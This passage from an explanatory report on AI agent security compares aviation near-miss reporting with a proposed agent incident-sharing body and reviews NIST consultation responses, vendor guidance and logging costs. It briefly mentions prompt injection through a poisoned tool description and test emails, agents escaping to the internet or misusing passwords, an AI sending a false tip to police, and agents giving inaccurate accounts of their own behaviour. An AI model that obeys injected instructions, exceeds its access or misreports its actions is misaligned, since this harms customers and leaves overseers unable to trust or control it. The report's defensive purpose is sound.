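Congress tried to make contributing less legally risky with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from certain lawsuits when they share threat indicators or defensive measures according to its rules. Those rules include removing unrelated personal information. The Act expired on 30 September 2025, and that November Congress revived it only until the end of January 2026. With extensions this short, the retailer's lawyers would need to check that the protection was in force on the day the company shared anything.

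The Act also fits some agent incidents better than others. The courier's poisoned tool description looks like a threat indicator, but an account of an agent that misused a password without any attacker is harder to classify, so a company might hesitate to rely on the Act to share it.

Protection from lawsuits seems to matter to people who might report incidents. Wei and Heim cite a survey of healthcare providers in which 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report if courts couldn't obtain the reports.

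Governments can also require reports. Wei and Heim describe a study of US states by Kesari, which found that a duty to report data breaches to the state's attorney general reduced identity theft complaints by an average of 10.1 per cent. This is rare evidence of an effect on harm, but the duty may have worked by making companies more careful rather than by helping others learn from the breaches.

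Kesari also found that some states didn't require companies to report the theft of encrypted data even if the thief also took the key. States that closed this loophole had 13.1 per cent fewer complaints about data breaches. SAFE's definition of a near miss could leave similar gaps, for example if it covered blocked tool calls but not calls that failed by luck.

### How aviation collects near misses

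The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) gives people a personal reason to report. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, pays for the system, but NASA runs it and can't fine an airline or suspend a pilot's licence.

Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction and climbs above the assigned altitude, but no other aircraft is nearby.

1. The pilot sends NASA an account of what happened, including what led to the mistake.
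2. NASA's analysts read it and may phone the pilot for details. If it reveals an urgent hazard, they alert the people who can fix it.
3. NASA removes the names and other identifying details. It returns the part of the form with the pilot's name on it, stamped with the date, as proof of the report.
4. If the FAA learns of the mistake from another source, it can still record a violation. But it normally waives the penalty if the pilot reported within ten days, the mistake was accidental, and the pilot has had no violation in the past five years. Crimes and accidents don't qualify.
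5. NASA adds the report to a public database and passes on lessons through alerts and a newsletter.

The waiver changes the incentives in the free-riding model, because a pilot must contribute reports, not just read other people's, to get protection from penalties.

According to Wei and Heim, the Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports and produced safety information that wasn't available elsewhere. But reporting is voluntary, so a rise in reports about one runway could mean that it has become more dangerous or that more pilots have decided to report. The number of reports also can't show how many accidents the system prevented.

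A similar system for US railways did much worse, even though NASA runs it too. Only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim attribute part of the aviation system's success to the FAA's early work with the industry, so a neutral organisation and confidential reports aren't enough.

The table compares ASRS with the draft of SAFE.

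| Feature | ASRS | SAFE (draft) |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the reports | NASA, which doesn't regulate aviation | A body with independent governance, still to be set up |
| Who reports | Individuals, such as pilots and air traffic controllers | Member companies |
| Is reporting compulsory? | No | Yes, for members, but joining is voluntary |
| Identities | NASA removes them | The first report is confidential, but affected organisations receive a notice |
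| Protection for reporters | Limited waiver of FAA penalties | No formal safe harbour |
| Near misses | A main purpose | "Certain near misses" |
| Feedback | Alerts, a newsletter and a public database | Public reports, tests, detection rules and recommended settings |

SAFE's biggest disadvantage is that, as a voluntary alliance, it can't protect members from a regulator's penalties. It could offer other rewards, such as giving detailed findings only to members that contribute.

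Removing identities from AI incident reports would also be harder. A report of climbing too high on a given day could have come from any of thousands of pilots, but few companies could have written one about 1,200 agents in a hacking test. Wei and Heim add that AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details, and that AI incidents occur across many industries rather than in one, as in aviation.

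### What carries over to agents

Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs told Infosecurity Magazine that agent failures are often "behavioral and non-deterministic". An agent may follow a malicious instruction on one run and ignore it on the next, even with the same model and text.

Conventional feeds apply only to the parts of an attack that stay fixed, such as the address that receives stolen data or the hash of a malicious skill, and an attacker can change the hash by editing one character of the skill. Delays of days or weeks also make feeds a weak defence against fast campaigns. Feeds have nothing to list when an agent uses permitted tools harmfully.

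A report can still describe a failure that varies from run to run. Stanford CRFM proposes that reports on AI flaws state how often the unwanted output appears for the relevant prompts. Recipients need this rate to work out how much testing is enough. Suppose the courier's poisoned description works on 1.5 per cent of runs. Another retailer that tested its own agent 20 times would have only about a 26 per cent chance of seeing the failure (1 − 0.985^20), and might wrongly conclude that the agent was safe. The retailer would need about 200 runs for a 95 per cent chance.

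Stanford CRFM also notes that a flaw in one AI system is often present in similar ones. This makes sharing more worthwhile, but the flaw may occur at a different rate in an agent with another model or harness, so each company would have to measure the rate for its own agents.

Whatever technology it uses, SAFE should learn from Automated Indicator Sharing and work out how much it would lose if its largest contributor left, as well as counting how many members contribute.

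Aviation's method carries over best to AI agents because its reports describe circumstances and don't need a fixed signature. No two pilots misread a chart in exactly the same way, but if 30 crews misread the same chart, somebody should redraw it. Similarly, another company would have little use for the exact messages that OpenAI's agents exchanged, but it could check whether its own agents can reach the internet through a shared package service, as OpenAI's did.

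Analysts of agent incidents, however, would have to rely more on complete logs, because a pilot can explain what caused the confusion but an agent's account of its own behaviour may be wrong. Developers also replace models much faster than airlines replace aircraft, so a finding about how often one model obeys a hidden instruction may be out of date within months. Findings about excessive permissions will still be useful for as long as companies grant them.

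## What organisations report and what experts advise

In January 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) asked the public how to secure AI agents. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes widely used security standards but doesn't regulate companies. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) was open for responses until 9 March.

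Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) analysed the answers for CAISI in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*. Respondents widely agreed that agents bring new security threats and that worries about these threats hold back adoption. They also agreed that basic cyber security principles still apply but need adapting. They saw a role for government in offering practical guidance, helping organisations share information and promoting standards.

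### Who answered, and what they wanted

More than 930 organisations and individuals commented, according to Cybersecurity Dive. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), a separate review by a US think tank, puts the number of substantive comments at over 80. If 40 respondents recommended a certain control, that would be about half of the substantive comments but only 4 per cent of all comments.

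Most of the filings that Wallsten and Oh Lam list come from trade associations or from companies that sell AI, cloud or security products. JPMorgan Chase is one of the few large companies on the list that mainly buys such products. Respondents also volunteered, so their views may differ from those of an ordinary retailer.

According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, respondents most often said that NIST should extend its existing security frameworks to cover agents instead of creating a separate one. For specific controls, they most often recommended combining narrow permissions, isolation (such as a sandbox) and checks while the agent runs. Perplexity, CrowdStrike and others wanted at least one layer of fixed rules outside the model. Many respondents also wanted each agent to have its own identity, with credentials that a company can cancel quickly, and wanted a person to approve the most consequential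 actions.

The software trade group BSA recommended checking the supply chain of agents' code, but scanners are not among the requests that Wallsten and Oh Lam describe as most repeated. Several respondents asked for shared resources, including a public database of AI vulnerabilities and exchanges of information between industries. Princeton researchers wanted standard reliability tests and argued that critical infrastructure needs agents that work 99.9 to 99.999 per cent of the time.

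Respondents disagreed about fixed rules. BSA argued that agents are hard to control with rules because they behave unpredictably, and that a static policy is difficult to enforce when they often switch between tools. BSA's and Perplexity's positions are closer than they seem, because although nobody can write a rule for every step an agent might take, the retailer can still forbid its agent to send messages to anyone who didn't write that day.

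Some of the other differences correspond to what each company sells. Okta, which sells identity software, wanted agents to have "first-class digital identities", while GoDaddy, which sells domain names, proposed a naming system for agents based on domain names. Either idea may be good, but a company's recommendation of something close to its own product is weak evidence that it works.

Trade associations wanted any guidance to be voluntary. Wallsten and Oh Lam doubt it would stay voluntary in practice, because courts, insurers and government buyers may treat a NIST standard as the measure of reasonable care. ACT, an association of app developers, warned that guidance written with very large companies in mind could shut out small ones. For a similar reason, TechNet, another trade group, wanted identity systems to work together so that new companies could enter the market.

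### How a survey can inflate incidents

A consultation collects recommendations, while a survey can collect companies' reports of what they actually do. The answers are useful only if the question matches what the reader wants to know.

A 2026 survey by the software company Zoho, reported in TechTarget's *News brief*, found that 90 per cent of organisations believed AI would strengthen their security, but only 8 per cent were equipped to deploy AI-powered security tools. Both figures concern using AI as a defence, so they don't show how many organisations protect their own AI agents with scanners or guardrails. TechTarget's summary doesn't give the number of respondents or the wording of the questions, and "equipped" could mean that an organisation owned suitable tools, had trained staff or simply felt ready. Zoho sells password software, so it can benefit from a finding that organisations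 are unprepared.

Answers to questions about incidents depend even more on wording. Suppose a guardrail vendor asks 200 companies whether they have had "a confirmed or suspected agent security incident" in the past year. The answers below are invented.

| What happened | Companies | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Data left the company | 10 | Yes |
| A guardrail blocked a suspicious call | 30 | Yes |
| Staff saw odd behaviour and never explained it | 60 | Yes |
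| Staff noticed nothing | 100 | No |

The vendor could announce that half of companies had suffered a confirmed or suspected incident, although only 5 per cent had confirmed losing data. The question also makes careful companies look worse, because a company with good logs will notice more suspicious calls than one with no logs. Companies with guardrails could therefore report more incidents even if the guardrails were preventing harm.

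Official definitions differ too. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for heads of security, defines an incident as a failure or misuse that creates, or could plausibly create, an unauthorised effect, which would probably include the blocked courier attack. In mid-October, NIST and two other US agencies published guidance on incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents. Its main category excludes actions that result from prompt injection or a backdoor, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive of the security firm Mitiga. The courier attack would not count under that definition.

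Four AI developers disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents between July and October, but the Mitiga executive counts more than 80.

A more useful survey would cover specific practices, such as whether a fixed rule limits where an agent can send customer data and when the company last tested that rule. The answers could show how common the practice is among the companies surveyed, but not how many attacks the rule stops. Companies that adopt such rules may also have more security staff or riskier agents, and either difference could change the number of incidents they report.

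### What the guidance puts first

OpenAI's guide ends with a checklist of seven steps. The right-hand column applies each step to the retailer.

| OpenAI's step | For the retailer's support agent |
|---|---|
| Know your agents | Record who is responsible for the agent, what it is for, and which data and tools it can reach |
| Prioritise by potential impact | Review it before an agent that only drafts internal notes |
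| Set a gate for expansion | Before adding a refund tool, write down how someone could abuse it |
| Limit authority to the task | Give access only to the order in question, and end that access with the task |
| Test safeguards realistically | Put a malicious instruction in a test email and check that no data leaves |
| Reassess meaningful changes | Review the courier's tool when it gains a new function |
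| Plan for intervention | Decide who can stop the agent and cancel its keys |

The fourth step also calls for an independent check before an agent contacts customers. Since this agent's whole job is to contact customers, the retailer would need either a person to approve every reply or an automatic check, such as its rule about recipients.

The last step involves both stopping the agent's task and cancelling its credentials. OpenAI points out that stopping a task may leave a working access token with another service, while cancelling a credential doesn't stop work already under way. Participants in a NIST workshop in May also noted that disconnecting one computer may not contain an agent that can act through several online services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

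The seven steps don't include scanning or sharing information with other companies. Elsewhere in the guide, OpenAI says scanning can help but can't replace knowing where a skill came from or enforcing limits while it runs. It prefers skills that a company owns and has reviewed over downloads from uncurated sources. It also says a model's advice should never be the only protection against an effect that must not happen automatically.

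The Frontier Model Forum gives similar advice but doesn't number its recommendations. Its brief covers the model, the controls around it, the harness and the tools, then recommends restricting what the agent can do and adding human oversight. The Forum warns that users who tire of approval requests may provide only an "illusion of oversight". OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications ranks risks. A company can use it to look for gaps, but the ranking alone doesn't determine which control to buy first.

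The customer keeps much of the responsibility for security even if another company runs the agent. OpenAI says a provider hosting an agent often does more to secure the service and keep customers' data apart. The customer still decides who may use the agent, what data it can reach, what it may do and when it needs approval. A customer that hosts the agent itself must also manage the computers and credentials. The Forum likewise expects companies that deploy agents to handle sandboxes, permissions and monitoring. OpenAI and the Forum's members sell AI models or services, so they have an interest in how this responsibility is divided.

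OpenAI supports its advice with existing standards and frameworks, not with test results. The order of its checklist is sensible, since a company can't limit an agent it doesn't know about. The Forum drew on discussions with security experts, and it acknowledges that many agent security problems still lack standard benchmarks. Neither OpenAI nor the Forum compares companies that followed such advice with companies that didn't.

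Agreement between these sources is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they are not independent. OpenAI belongs to the Forum, both responded to CAISI, and OpenAI's guide cites CAISI's analysis and OWASP's list. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, two respondents cited adaptive attacks that beat defences more than 90 per cent of the time. That matches the result from Nasr and colleagues, so several experts may be relying on a single experiment.

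The retailer can still use expert agreement to choose sensible precautions before better evidence exists, and to see what an insurer or court might expect of it. It would need other evidence to estimate how much any of those precautions would reduce its losses.

### Costs that experiments leave out

Defences cause delays and false alarms, and someone has to write the policies, keep the list of agents up to date, review new tools and respond to alerts. CRA (2026), in a response to CAISI on behalf of computing researchers, asked NIST to define specific roles for companies that use coding agents, including a code owner, a security reviewer and a model operator. In a small company, one person might do all three jobs, but then nobody independent would review that person's decisions.

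Monitoring agents outside office hours is expensive. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes more than four full-time employees, before allowing for holidays or illness. The retailer could avoid most of this cost by running its agent only while staff are at work. A company whose agents work overnight would need an on-call rota or an outside service, and whoever took the call would need the authority to stop the agent.

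Older software can make the recommended controls hard to install. OpenAI advises companies to give agents short-lived credentials for specific tasks. If the retailer's order database accepts only one shared password, the retailer must replace the database or put another program in front of it to check each request. The retailer also has to connect records from the harness, the database and the mail system so staff can trace a message back to the task that produced it. OpenAI warns that controls that make ordinary work difficult can push employees towards tools with less oversight.

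Logs create a conflict between security and privacy. An investigator may need the exact text that misled an agent, especially since the agent may behave differently when somebody tries to reproduce the incident. But a complete log of the retailer's agent would contain customers' names, addresses and complaints, which a thief could steal from the log instead of the database.

OpenAI recommends keeping details of the action and the decision to allow it, while removing or protecting sensitive content. For example, the retailer could record the order number, the recipient and the rule that allowed the reply, without copying the customer's email. It could keep the courier's tool descriptions in full, since they shouldn't contain customer data. But if the original email were later lost, investigators might be unable to work out why the agent acted as it did.

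Companies that keep logs only briefly may also delete evidence before anyone knows it is needed. The Mitiga executive gives three examples from 2026. A false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to police went undetected for 72 days, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach, and Google took about four months to confirm another breach. Keeping logs for 30 days would not have been enough in any of these cases, and keeping them for 90 days would have covered only the first two. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to examine how logging should change for AI systems, so companies may have to revise their logging practices.

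A company that rents a hosted agent may not hold the most important records. The Mitiga executive says the vendor keeps the step-by-step record of the agent's work, while the customer has only its own systems' logs. From those logs, the retailer could see that its agent read Jane Smith's order, but perhaps not which email prompted it. Participants in the NIST workshop called for stronger contracts on vendors' duties and notifying customers of incidents. The retailer could ask for a fixed deadline for such notices, access to its agent's records and a way to export them if it changes supplier.

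Buying the model, guardrail and logs from one supplier reduces the work of connecting them, but one outage, price rise or security failure can then affect all three. The retailer could keep its policies and logs in formats that other products can read, though it would have to retest the policies after switching suppliers.

If a larger company buys the developer of an independent scanner or guardrail, the new owner could raise the price, end support for competitors' models or fold the tool into a bigger package. An open licence lets the retailer keep using the version it has, but somebody still has to fix flaws and add detection rules for new attacks. Before relying on a small developer's tool, the retailer should find out how much notice it would get of a change and how long a replacement would take to install.
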